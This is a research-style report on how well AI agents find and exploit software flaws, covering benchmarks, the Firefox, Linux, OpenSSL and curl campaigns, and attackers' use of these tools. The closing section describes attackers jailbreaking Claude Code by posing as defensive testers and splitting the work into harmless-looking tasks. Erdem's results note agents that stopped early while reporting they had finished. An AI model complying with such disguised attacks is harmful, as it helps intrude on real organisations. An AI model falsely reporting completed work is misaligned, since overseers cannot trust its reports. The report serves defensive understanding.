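Help Net Security calls the jump real but narrower than it sounds. The 181 exploits are successful attempts, not 181 different flaws. Anthropic also scored the test with the top two bugs removed, so a few bugs probably account for many of the successes. The target was a program that imitates a Firefox tab without the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a compromised tab and the rest of the computer. A real attacker would need another exploit to get past the sandbox. The comparison between the models is still fair because all three had the same target.

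### From a crash to full control

Another of Anthropic's tests covers both finding and exploiting flaws. An agent starts at one of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz and has one run to cause the worst crash it can. Anthropic grades the result on a five-level scale, from a basic crash at level 1 to complete control over what the program does next at level 5.

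Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached level 1 between 150 and 175 times, level 2 about 100 times and level 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2, a little over twice as many as either earlier model, and a handful at levels 3 and 4. It also reached level 5, full control of the program, on ten fully patched targets, while the earlier models never did. Most of the improvement was in exploiting flaws. Even so, only about one in 60 of its crashes led to full control, and it reached level 5 at only one entry point in 700.

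Later models show that the skills of finding and exploiting flaws can improve separately. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had become better at identifying flaws but was still far behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Mythos 5, released in June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, from September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Mythos 5 across the company's cybersecurity tests.

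### From a published flaw to an exploit

A patch helps anyone writing an exploit for an n-day, because it shows where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview the CVE identifiers of some patched Linux flaws and the code changes that fixed them, and the model built working exploits without further help. One of the harder ones, which gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, took less than a day and cost under $2,000. The researchers estimate that such work has usually taken a skilled researcher days to weeks per flaw. That cost is for one success, not an average that includes failures.

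Two academic benchmarks measure this ability on larger sets of patched flaws. ExploitBench comes from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, and ExploitGym from four universities and research institutes. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report how Anthropic's models did on both:

| | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
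| Flaws | 41, all in the V8 engine | 898, in V8, the Linux kernel and other open-source programs |
| What the agent receives | The flawed version and the patch | The source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it |
| Limit | 300 turns | Two hours |
| Standard protections | On | Off |
| Exploited by Opus 4.6 | 0 | 15 |
| Exploited by Mythos Preview | 21 | 157 |

ExploitBench gave each model six tries per flaw, three of them with reminders to use its time well. To succeed, the model had to take control of the whole V8 process, which is like controlling one tab in a browser. A program scored the attempts and reran each exploit with the target's memory arranged in different ways, so an exploit that worked in only one arrangement failed.

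The public exploits for one flaw, CVE-2023-6702, worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that almost always worked. This reliability matters because an attacker may get only one attempt at a target. Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's creators, had privately discussed the approach used in Mythos Preview's exploit with the author of a public exploit, but they had dismissed it as too complex.

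Mythos Preview's ExploitGym score of 157 out of 898 looks low partly because some of the flaws can't give an attacker control. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that, according to the benchmark's creators, only 60% to 70% of the flaws probably can. On that estimate, Mythos Preview exploited 25% to 29% of the exploitable flaws. In another 69 cases, it broke in through a different flaw from the one it had been given. The benchmark doesn't count these cases, though an attacker would consider them successes.

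Scores have risen since. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company measured a score of 42.4% on ExploitGym. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3%. If OpenAI used all 898 flaws, Astra exploited about 381, or 61% to 71% of those that are probably exploitable. OpenAI tested without the safeguards it applies to the released model, so these scores don't show what an ordinary customer can get from it.

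Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench. MindFort's *How good is GPT-6 Astra for cybersecurity* describes a version of the test in which the agent had to exploit 20 serious V8 flaws in real releases of Chrome, so the score doesn't mean 41 out of 41. Astra scored 39.0% on another version, dated June to August 2026. The newer set may be harder, or Astra may have seen material about the older flaws in training. Carlini and colleagues noticed that Mythos Preview sometimes referred to published walkthroughs when exploiting known Linux flaws.

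Cheng and colleagues also tested Anthropic's models on 12 smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and transfer money. Thieves had exploited all 12 after the models' training data ended, so memory of those thefts can't explain the models' success. In simulation, with eight tries per contract, Mythos Preview exploited every contract and took a total of $35 million. The next-best model took about $20 million.

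### How much the agent is told

In 2024, Fang and colleagues found that a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of the published flaws in their test when given the CVE descriptions and 7% without them. Models have changed since then, but information about the flaw still matters a great deal.

*AXE* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 40 critical flaws in web applications, disclosed in May and June 2024. Agents that could only interact with the running application exploited 10% of them. A single agent that also had the source code, the type of flaw and its location exploited 17.5%. The AXE system, which divides the same job among specialised agents, exploited 30%, or 12 flaws, within five attempts per flaw. The researchers had worked out the locations by hand from patches, advisories and public exploits, and real bug reports are often less precise.

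The benchmark's original study also ran ZAP, a conventional web application scanner, once on each of the 40 flaws, and ZAP identified none of them. ZAP isn't an exploit library, however, and neither study counted how many of the 40 flaws had a Metasploit module. That count would have been more useful to an attacker choosing between tools.

### Four hundred attacks on one machine

Most of these scores come from a few attempts per flaw, so they reveal little about how consistent an agent is. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four models attack the same practice machine 100 times each. It ran three services: a deliberately flawed web shop, a login server with a weak password, and a file server that let anyone read a file of passwords. A run counted as a full success if the agent exploited all three within 25 steps. The 100 runs of each model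 ended as follows:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | 85 | 61 | 56 | 25 |
| An outage interrupted the run | 0 | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent stopped too early, reporting that it had finished | 0 | 0 | 21 | 52 |
| Agent gave up within three steps | 8 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Agent ran out of steps | 7 | 0 | 23 | 3 |

The top row doesn't reliably rank the models, because Anthropic's servers were overloaded on the night of the Claude runs and Erdem's software didn't retry the failed requests. Claude succeeded in all 61 runs that the outage didn't spoil, and may well have been the most reliable of the four. An early draft of the paper wrongly counted the server errors as Claude refusing to attack, and reported a refusal rate of 42%. No model persisted in refusing, although Erdem tested only one set of instructions, which described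 the attack as an authorised test.

The models also ran under different settings. Erdem meant to run all four at the same temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, but by mistake ran Claude at 1.0 and the others at 0.3. Qwen, which ran on a local computer, kept its full history, while the other three saw only about the last five exchanges. The difference in history may help explain why Qwen took passwords from the file server and tried them on the login server in 57% of its runs, while Claude and Gemini never did. It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini also had the short history and did this in 49% of its runs.

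All four models were small or old when they were run in March 2026. Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini are their makers' cheap versions, and Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025. The software around them also helped by naming suitable tools, listing the attack's phases and prompting any agent that got stuck. The study is therefore useful evidence of how much one agent's results vary, but it doesn't show how well the best current agents attack.

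GPT-4o-mini went through the phases of the attack in 98 different sequences in 100 runs, and Gemini in 48. A defender therefore can't count on recognising such an agent by the order of its steps, though all four agents began by scanning the machine, which is easy to notice.

Erdem's agents also failed differently from a Metasploit module. A module that fails because the target differs from the ones its author tested will often fail again on the same machine. The agents failed on a machine that other runs of the same model broke into. They gave up after a discouraging scan, stopped without trying one of the services, or spent their steps on something else. It is therefore sensible to run an agent again after it fails, as long as nobody is monitoring the target.

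### Agents that use Metasploit

An agent that runs Metasploit modules can have both kinds of failure. One example is APT-Agent, which Li and colleagues tested with GPT-4o as its model on Metasploitable 2, a practice machine full of known flaws. The agent had ten runs at each of seven services, and in each run it had to break in through that service and retrieve a file. It succeeded in 59 of the 70 runs (84%), ranging from seven out of ten on the web server and the chat server to ten out of ten on one of the file servers.

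All seven services were vulnerable to at least one Metasploit module, and when the agent had to guess a password, Li and colleagues gave it a short list that contained the right one. Someone who knew which module to use would probably have succeeded nearly every time. In at least three of the agent's 11 failures, the break-in itself worked. Twice, Metasploit opened a connection to the machine but the agent failed to use it, and once the agent got in but then kept repeating the same commands.

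Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed:

| Version | Successes in 70 runs |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 59 |
| Without correction of module names | 50 |
| Without a record of past commands and their results | 46 |
| Without either | 38 |

In these runs, the agent requested 53 modules, 16 of which didn't exist. The name correction fixed ten of them. A current model might invent fewer names, and looking names up in the library would prevent almost all of these errors, so this weakness is probably one of the easiest to fix.

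The test doesn't show what the model added to Metasploit, because nobody ran Metasploit without the model. A fair baseline would be a simple script that matches each service to a module and runs it. On a practice machine with well-known flaws, such a script might do better than the agent. The agent should be more useful when the right module isn't obvious or the first one fails.

### Better models or better planning

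Li and colleagues conclude that reliability depends less on the size of the model than on safeguards like their name correction. But GPT-3.5-Turbo and a small Llama model never succeeded in the same system, which counts against that view. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran five earlier systems with four models each. They argue instead that much of what the systems add makes up for weaknesses that newer models no longer have.

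On 104 web tasks, the five systems completed between 27% and 39% with GPT-4o and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. Every system improved with GPT-5, and the weakest then beat the strongest with GPT-4o. The evidence that the systems are becoming more alike is weaker, because the gap between best and worst shrank only from 12 percentage points to nine. Deng and colleagues say the systems completed seven to eight of 13 practice machines with GPT-5, but their results include a system that completed only four.

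Their analysis of failures is sounder. They read the records of 200 failed runs and sorted them into two groups. In 42%, the agent had the right idea but lacked a tool, used one wrongly or misread its output. In the other 58%, it had what it needed but planned badly. It forgot passwords it had found, committed too early to one line of attack, or kept exploring and never attacked. Two of the ways runs ended in Erdem's table, stopping too early and running out of steps, look like planning failures.

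Better tools would have fixed 68% of the failures on the web tasks, which usually take one to three steps, but only 21% of those on a simulated company network of five Windows machines, where an attack takes five to ten steps. Deng and colleagues therefore built an agent that keeps estimating how hard its current line of attack is, using factors such as the number of steps remaining and the strength of the evidence, and drops it if the prospects are poor. In a controlled comparison, adding these estimates cut the rate of planning failures from 58% to 27%.

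The new system, PentestGPT v2, completed up to 91% of the web tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 61% for the best earlier system. It took over 12 of the 13 practice machines and four of the five Windows machines. No earlier system had taken over more than two of the Windows machines. Its makers ran these tests themselves, but the gain on the Windows network supports their main argument that long attacks need better planning as well as better models.

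### Attacks on whole networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must carry out an entire attack by itself. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in two of ten attempts.

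GPT-5.5 did much better on separate tasks, solving 71.4% of the institute's expert-level ones. Long attacks are harder partly because each added step is another chance to fail. If an agent got each of 32 steps right 95% of the time and could not retry, it would complete the whole attack in about 19% of attempts (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). Real agents can retry, and some steps are much harder than others, but a small improvement in each step can still greatly increase the chance of completing the attack.

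The institute's other range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. Digital Watch wrote that no model had completed it, but Epoch AI later reported that Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. The institute had first tested an early version of the model and then the stronger one that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%.

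Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, has a similar benchmark called CyScenarioBench. Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its runs, Mythos Preview completed 29.2%, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark completed none.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* contains some of the latest results. On shorter challenges, Astra averaged 100% both at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol had earlier scored 94% and 85%. These challenges can't measure further improvement, so only the longer scenarios can still distinguish between the strongest models.

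### What undefended targets leave out

Most of these targets have no one defending them. The Firefox test had no sandbox, ExploitGym turned off standard protections, and Metasploitable 2 was built to be broken into. Deng and colleagues also point out that hacking puzzles always have a solution, whereas a real system may have no exploitable flaw. An agent that never gives up is well suited to a puzzle, but on a real network it may waste a lot of time and attract attention.

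Some of the newest tests do include defences, with mixed results. OpenAI rates Astra's cybersecurity abilities as "Critical", the highest level on its risk scale. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), this means the model, with suitable tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in several well-protected systems without a person directing each step. Irregular agrees that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two findings are compatible if "well-protected" systems have weaker defences than "fully hardened" ones.

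Irregular also tests how well a model evades detection. Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, so this ability hardly changed while the others improved. Evasion matters more on a real network than in a laboratory, where an attacker can fail and try again without consequence. At 25% per run, Qwen would need 11 runs to have a 96% chance of taking all three of Erdem's services at least once. If a defender noticed the first run and blocked the attacker, the chance would stay at 25%.

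## Large searches of software in real use

During 2026, AI companies, security firms and software developers used language models to search for flaws in some of the most heavily tested programs in the world. Developers, fuzzers and paid researchers had already examined this code for years, so finding a new flaw in it is better evidence of skill than finding one that a contest organiser planted. But these searches weren't experiments, and hardly anyone ran a fuzzer on the same budget for comparison. Whoever ran the searches also chose the target and decided what to publish, so a search that found nothing would probably never have become public.

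### Firefox: from false alarms to 423 fixes in a month

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tried language models for a few years before they were of much use. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes early audits in which models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read high-risk code and reported suspected flaws. The audits showed some promise, but too many reports were false for Mozilla to use the method on a large scale. An engineer has to spend time ruling out each false report, even though it takes almost no effort to produce.

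The first large batch of good reports came from Anthropic's search with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Ben Asher and colleagues say that the model reported a memory error in Firefox's JavaScript engine after 20 minutes. While the researchers were checking and submitting that flaw, the model produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then asked them to send everything in bulk, without checking each crash first. The search covered nearly 6,000 files and led to the 112 reports mentioned earlier. The bugs were real, but only 22 of them, about a fifth, were vulnerabilities, and Mozilla rated 14 of those as high severity.

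Mozilla then built its own scaffold on top of its fuzzing systems. An agent searches one file and has to write a test case that triggers the suspected bug, which eliminates most speculative reports. Engineers watched the first runs live and adjusted the instructions, then ran many agents in parallel on temporary virtual machines. The rest of the pipeline removes duplicates, sorts the reports and tracks each fix until it ships. Because the model is replaceable, Mozilla could switch from Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview without rebuilding anything.

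In April 2026 Mozilla shipped fixes for 423 security bugs. It gives exact numbers for two of the sources and says that the remaining 111 bugs split roughly into thirds:

| Source | Bugs fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 | 64% |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 | 9% |
| Other models in the same pipeline | About 37 | 9% |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | About 37 | 9% |
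| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 | 10% |

Mozilla's models therefore account for about eight in ten of the fixes. In 2025, Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month from all sources, so it fixed more in April alone than in all of that year. Fuzzing and the other internal methods were still productive, finding about 37 bugs, which is more than Mozilla fixed in a typical month of 2025.

April was also the first month in which users received large numbers of fixes for bugs found by a much stronger model, and some of those bugs were 15 or 20 years old. A new method finds many accumulated bugs at first and fewer once those are gone, as happened when projects joined OSS-Fuzz. April's total is therefore a poor guide to what the pipeline will find in an ordinary month.

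Mozilla's account is more credible than an AI company's would be, because Mozilla doesn't sell the model and had to fix whatever the model found. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. The account doesn't include the cost of running the models, so the search can't be compared with fuzzing on price.

### What the 271 bugs were

Of the 271 bugs in Firefox 150, Mozilla rated 180 (66%) as high severity, 80 (30%) as moderate and 11 (4%) as low. A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the bug. Moderate bugs would be just as serious, but they require unusual and complicated steps from the victim. Low-severity bugs are mostly nuisances, such as harmless crashes.

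Mozilla's engineers rate a bug high if a sanitizer reports certain kinds of memory error. They generally don't build exploits, and instead assume that a determined attacker could exploit any of these errors. That is sensible for a developer, who would rather fix a harmless bug than leave a dangerous one, but it makes 180 an upper estimate of how many bugs an attacker could use. To take over a computer, an attacker would usually need further exploits to get out of the sandbox.

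The number 271 has caused confusion because it doesn't appear in Mozilla's security advisories. Mozilla groups bugs it finds internally under shared CVEs, and the advisories for Firefox 150 contain three of these, covering 154, 55 and 107 bugs. The total is 316, which is 45 more than 271, because the groups also include bugs found by fuzzing, manual inspection and other models. Three other CVEs name Anthropic, but they are for bugs the company had reported months earlier.

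Mozilla's explanation is consistent and its numbers add up, but outsiders have to rely on Mozilla for the split between the 271 and the 45, because it normally keeps bug reports private for several months after a fix. It published 12 of the reports early so that people could judge their quality. One describes a bug in which a web page table with more than 65,535 rows overflows a number that Firefox uses for layout. Fuzzers had missed this bug for years, as they had the similar flaw in FFmpeg.

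### Where the browser's defences held

Several of the 12 reports describe sandbox escapes, which Mozilla considers notoriously hard to find by fuzzing. To look for them, the agent is allowed to alter Firefox's code, as long as the altered code runs only inside the sandboxed process. This imitates an attacker who has already taken over that process and wants to reach the rest of the browser.

The agents' logs also contain many failed attempts to escape the sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Researchers had escaped this way in earlier years. Rather than repair each case separately, Mozilla froze the prototypes in the privileged part of the browser so that nothing could change them.

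That is encouraging for defenders, because a single design change blocked a whole family of attacks, including ones nobody had thought of yet. It is also one of the few published examples of something a strong model tried and failed to do, since most accounts of these searches list only finds.

### Linux: from 2,308 candidates to 948 exploits

OpenAI went further than Mozilla by having its agents build exploits. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes an October search of the Linux kernel for ways to escalate privileges. An attacker would first need an ordinary user's access to the machine, so the results don't mean that anyone can break into a Linux server over the internet.

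According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026), agents found candidate flaws, reproduced them, tried to exploit them and wrote patches. Human researchers then reviewed the results before sending anything to the kernel's maintainers. OpenAI introduced the model behind the agents a day later as GPT-6 Cyber, for selected customers.

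*$1279 за каждый root. OpenAI натравила ИИ на ядро Linux* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language account, adds that the agents first picked 5,034 places to examine, containing 2.8 million lines, or about 7% of the code. The agents looked for places that matter for security and that an ordinary user can reach, so the rate of flaws there is not a reliable estimate for the other 93%.

The agents needed 12 hours to list 2,308 candidates and reproduced 1,724 of them within 30 hours. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) supplies the number of exploits before OpenAI removed duplicates. The whole run cost $1,213,430 in model use, which gives this funnel:

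| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage | Total cost divided by this number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 2,308 | | $526 |
| Reproduced in a virtual machine | 1,724 | 74.7% | $704 |
| Working privilege-escalation exploits | 1,169 | 67.8% | $1,038 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 | 81.1% | $1,280 |

Overall, 41% of the candidates became distinct flaws with a working exploit. Not all of the 584 candidates that dropped out at the first step were false positives, because for some of them the agents ran out of time or lacked the right test conditions. The false positive rate was therefore at most about 25%. The agents also demonstrated 291 information leaks among the reproduced flaws that had no privilege-escalation exploit.

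The usual comparison, 948 exploits from 1,724 reproduced flaws, gives a success rate of 55%. That probably understates the agents' success, because OpenAI seems to have removed duplicates only from the exploits. If duplicates were equally common among all the reproduced flaws, the agents would have exploited closer to 68% of the distinct flaws.

The $1,280 figure includes the cost of writing patches, which an attacker would skip, but leaves out the cost of developing the pipeline and of having researchers review the results. OpenAI compared the cost with past prizes at Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN, two contests that pay for working exploits, and estimated a notional value of $18.9 million to $66.3 million, or about $20,000 to $70,000 per exploit. Nobody would pay those prices for 948 exploits at once, since the prizes are high partly because such exploits have been scarce, but the comparison does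 show how far the cost of producing one has fallen.

In an earlier run in July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found and exploited 166 distinct flaws for $513,690, or about $3,090 each. The October run found 5.7 times as many for 2.4 times the money, although Linux developers had been fixing flaws in the meantime. The lower cost per flaw doesn't contradict Böhme and Falk's finding about the rising cost of each flaw, because the model had changed between runs.

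### How far people have checked the Linux results

An exploit is easy to check in principle, by seeing whether it gives an ordinary user full control. OpenAI's agents ran their exploits in virtual machines with a common version of Linux and its standard protections switched on, which makes this a harder test than ExploitGym.

The test could still credit an exploit to the wrong flaw. Antipov reports that in an early run, 20 of 200 successful exploits gained full control through a different flaw from the one the agent was supposed to exploit. This wouldn't matter to an attacker, but it would distort a count of exploitable flaws. OpenAI tightened the procedure after noticing the problem.

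OpenAI has forwarded hundreds of reports and proposed patches to the maintainers, starting with the most serious. Radar Digital reports that by the end of the ten-day search and analysis, 61 of the flaws had fixes in the main version of the kernel, 43 had patches in preparation and 299 were under public discussion. If these groups don't overlap, they cover 403 of the 948 flaws, or 43%. These counts include work that Linux developers were doing independently, so they don't measure how quickly maintainers respond to OpenAI.

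Even so, finding flaws was clearly faster than fixing them. If six a day is a typical pace, fixing the other 887 would take nearly five months. The delay remains even when a patch has been written, because a maintainer has to check that it fixes the cause and breaks nothing else.

### OpenSSL: twelve flaws out of twelve

OpenSSL, the encryption library, is a smaller target than Firefox or Linux, and people have examined it at least as closely. On 27 January 2026 the project announced twelve new vulnerabilities, all of which the security company AISLE (2026) had found with an AI system. One was high severity, one moderate and ten low. Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* reports that some dated back to 1998 and that AISLE had begun its analysis in August 2025.

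AISLE's twelve out of twelve comes from a single release, which gathered up findings the company had reported over the autumn and winter. A longer period gives a better estimate of its share of OpenSSL discoveries. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) quotes the company's figure of 13 out of the 14 OpenSSL CVEs assigned in 2025. Fort, in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, reports that AISLE also found five of the seven flaws that the project fixed in April 2026. Over three releases, AISLE found 20 out of 23 flaws.

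These totals come from the company that sells the system, but OpenSSL's own records independently support them. OpenSSL decides what counts as a vulnerability, how serious it is and who gets the credit. Its list, *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, credits the moderate flaw jointly to two AISLE researchers and someone from another company, so AISLE wasn't always the only finder. Advisories don't show how many suspected flaws a searcher discarded or how much each accepted one cost.

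OpenSSL also accepted AISLE's fixes for half of the flaws the company found in these releases, and TechRadar reported praise for the quality of AISLE's reports.

### Would fuzzers have found the same flaws?

Fuzzing may be able to find these flaws, even though fuzzers had been running on all three programs for years without finding them.

The moderate OpenSSL flaw is a good reason to doubt that conclusion. The library failed to check certain values in a file, and a bad value could make it write past the end of a memory buffer, which is the kind of error a sanitizer detects. The flaw affects only versions from 3.4 onwards, so fuzzers had not had decades to find it. A fuzzer with a test driver for this code, and starting files that used the feature, might well have found it. Fuzzers may therefore have missed the flaw because of how they were set up rather than because of a limit of fuzzing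 itself.

A fuzzer seems less likely to find some of the Firefox bugs, such as sandbox escapes that depend on which process should trust which data. For most of the hundreds of flaws in these campaigns, though, outsiders can't tell whether a fuzzer could have found them.

A fair test would give a fuzzer the same budget. At the four cents per processor-hour assumed earlier, the $1.21 million that OpenAI spent on Linux would buy about 30 million processor-hours. No one seems to have published what syzkaller, Google's kernel fuzzer, would find with that much extra time. It probably wouldn't find very much if it ran exactly as before, because returns diminish quickly. But it could find a lot more if experts spent part of the money on better descriptions of the kernel's inputs.

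Language models therefore found flaws that past fuzzing had missed, but it is unclear how many of those flaws future fuzzing would also miss. The people best placed to find out are already using language models to improve their fuzzers.

### Patch the Planet: a fuzzing lab in a day

The clearest case of this comes from a programme that OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits started in June 2026 to help open-source projects. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), Trail of Bits engineers describe using GPT-5.5-Cyber and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a complete fuzzing lab in less than a day. The lab covered dozens of entry points into the software, across several platforms and versions, and included new starting inputs. The engineers set the goals and refined the instructions. The model then used coverage measurements to choose where to extend the fuzzing and discarded weak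 candidates.

Trail of Bits estimates, from experience rather than measurement, that the same work would ordinarily take at least several weeks by hand. OpenAI doesn't report how many flaws the lab found or how its coverage compares with a lab built by experts. But if a model can do most of a specialist's set-up work in a day, many gaps caused by missing test drivers could disappear, including some that now make language models look better than fuzzers.

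The engineers also used the model to build oracles. Two programs that implement the same protocol should respond the same way to the same input, so a difference suggests at least one of them is wrong. Comparing them normally requires a lot of custom code to connect each program to a common test. Codex wrote and revised that code, and the team had results within days instead of weeks or months. In separate work, the engineers had Codex turn written specifications into tests. Both methods can expose logic errors that never cause a crash.

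By the time of the June report, the team had worked on 19 projects, identified hundreds of security issues and got dozens of patches accepted. An engineer reviewed every issue before a maintainer saw it because, according to OpenAI, its models still produce a high volume of false positives. The engineers reproduced the evidence, compared it with the project's documentation, removed duplicates and corrected the severity. The programme's results therefore depend on a full-time team of specialists as well as a model, and most people who use a model to search somebody else's code have no such team.

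Other people also found some of the same flaws. OpenAI says that two days before the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin, Mozilla fixed a Firefox flaw found with GPT-5.5, and that the fix led five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox to withdraw. If so, several human experts had probably been relying on the same flaw. In October, OpenAI reported that the security company Calif had used GPT-5.6 Sol to identify a critical flaw in PHP, the language behind many websites. Wiz, another company, discovered it independently. Fixing it took about two months of coordination between maintainers, researchers and security providers. Such overlap weakens the claim that models find flaws nobody else can, but it makes their finds more useful to defenders, because a third group may find a flaw that two have already found.

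### curl: from junk to too many good reports

AI-generated reports that no team has checked can harm the project that receives them. The best-documented case is curl, the data-transfer program. Its creator, Daniel Stenberg, used to offer rewards for reported vulnerabilities, and during 2025 the reward programme filled with worthless submissions written by chatbots. In *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, Stenberg describes reports that cited functions that don't exist or treated harmless uses of common functions as flaws. The reports were long and elaborate, and a maintainer had to check each claim by hand. Eventually fewer than one report in twenty was any good.

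LWN, a news site about free software, reports that Stenberg tried several remedies. He asked reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped answering honestly after three or four reports. Banning offenders didn't work because they could open a new account the next day. Shaming them in public helped a little. He closed the reward programme at the end of January 2026, in the same week that OpenSSL announced its twelve flaws.

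The way bugs were reported helps explain why the two projects' experiences differed. AISLE's researchers worked with the OpenSSL team on each find, whereas many of curl's reporters apparently forwarded chatbot output in the hope of a reward. Still, *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that Stenberg by then knew of more than a hundred AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes in curl.

Within a few months the junk reports had almost disappeared. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg reports that 15% to 16% of submissions were now vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI reports became common. Many of the others described real bugs with no security impact. He thought almost every reporter was using AI, judging by the wording and how often two people sent the same detailed finding.

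The curl project stopped paying rewards for reports at about the same time as the models improved. Ending the rewards must have discouraged some speculative reports. But when Stenberg asked other projects, more than two dozen, including Django, git and Wireshark, said they had seen the same trend. The poll was informal, and people who had noticed a change were more likely to answer. Still, those projects hadn't all stopped paying rewards in the same month, so better models and better checking by reporters are probably the main cause.

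Better reports haven't reduced the work for curl's maintainers, because reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025. Suppose curl received 100 reports in some period of 2025, at the worst ratio of one good report in twenty. Five would describe vulnerabilities and 95 would not. In an equally long period of 2026, curl would receive 200 reports, of which about 31 would describe vulnerabilities and 169 would not. The maintainers would then have about six times as many flaws to fix, and more reports to reject.

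In April Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, a record for the project. At the same confirmation rate, that would mean about 320 reports in the year, or nearly one a day. Mozilla could assign more than 100 people to its fixes, but many open-source projects have only a few maintainers, often unpaid, and a correct report is of little use to them if nobody has time to act on it.

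Stenberg mentions a suggestion that the flood will level off within a few years, as the finds from fuzzing did. It hadn't obviously done so by November. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reports 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla had spent the spring clearing of bugs. But that search used a newer model, as did the October run on Linux. Testing for a plateau would require running the same model on the same code until it stopped finding flaws, while developers keep adding new code with new mistakes.

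## Case reports of attackers using these tools

Criminals and spies were using penetration testers' tools, such as Metasploit and the commercial tool Cobalt Strike, long before language models could carry out attacks. Reports of AI-assisted attacks should therefore be compared with these earlier attacks.

### Metasploit and Cobalt Strike in the wrong hands

Fortra sells Cobalt Strike to penetration testers, who use it to imitate intruders. It is mostly useful after a break-in, when it lets the attacker control compromised machines from a central server. Criminals generally use pirated copies.

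In January 2021 the security company Recorded Future reported finding more than 10,000 control servers during 2020. Cobalt Strike accounted for 1,441 of them and Metasploit for 1,122, together about 25%. The count misses well-hidden servers and may include some that belong to legitimate testers. Cisco's security research group, Talos, found Cobalt Strike in 66% of the ransomware attacks it handled in one quarter of 2020.

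Intelligence services use these tools too, although they have the resources to write their own. A tool with thousands of other users saves them work and gives investigators less evidence of who carried out an attack. In 2018 the security company ESET reported that Turla, a Russian espionage group, had begun using Metasploit in the early stages of its attacks. The Russian hackers who compromised the software company SolarWinds in 2020 used Cobalt Strike on some of their victims' networks.

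Police and companies have had some success against pirated copies of Cobalt Strike. In June 2024 an international police operation identified 690 internet addresses linked to criminal use, and internet providers took down 593 of them. Fortra reported in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it could see had fallen by 80% in two years.

### Espionage with Claude Code

In November 2025 Anthropic described a campaign, detected two months earlier, in which attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible.

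The attackers told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security company and split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude scanned networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploit code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it collected. It mostly ran ordinary open-source tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, and the group used little software of its own.

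Anthropic could read the attackers' sessions, so it had strong evidence of what the model did. Its estimate that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work is harder to interpret, because the share of work doesn't reflect the importance of each decision. People stepped in at only four to six points in each campaign, but they made important decisions there, such as whether to go from scanning to breaking in. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's inference that the attackers were linked to the Chinese state, and several security researchers complained that the company had published no technical traces for defenders to look for.

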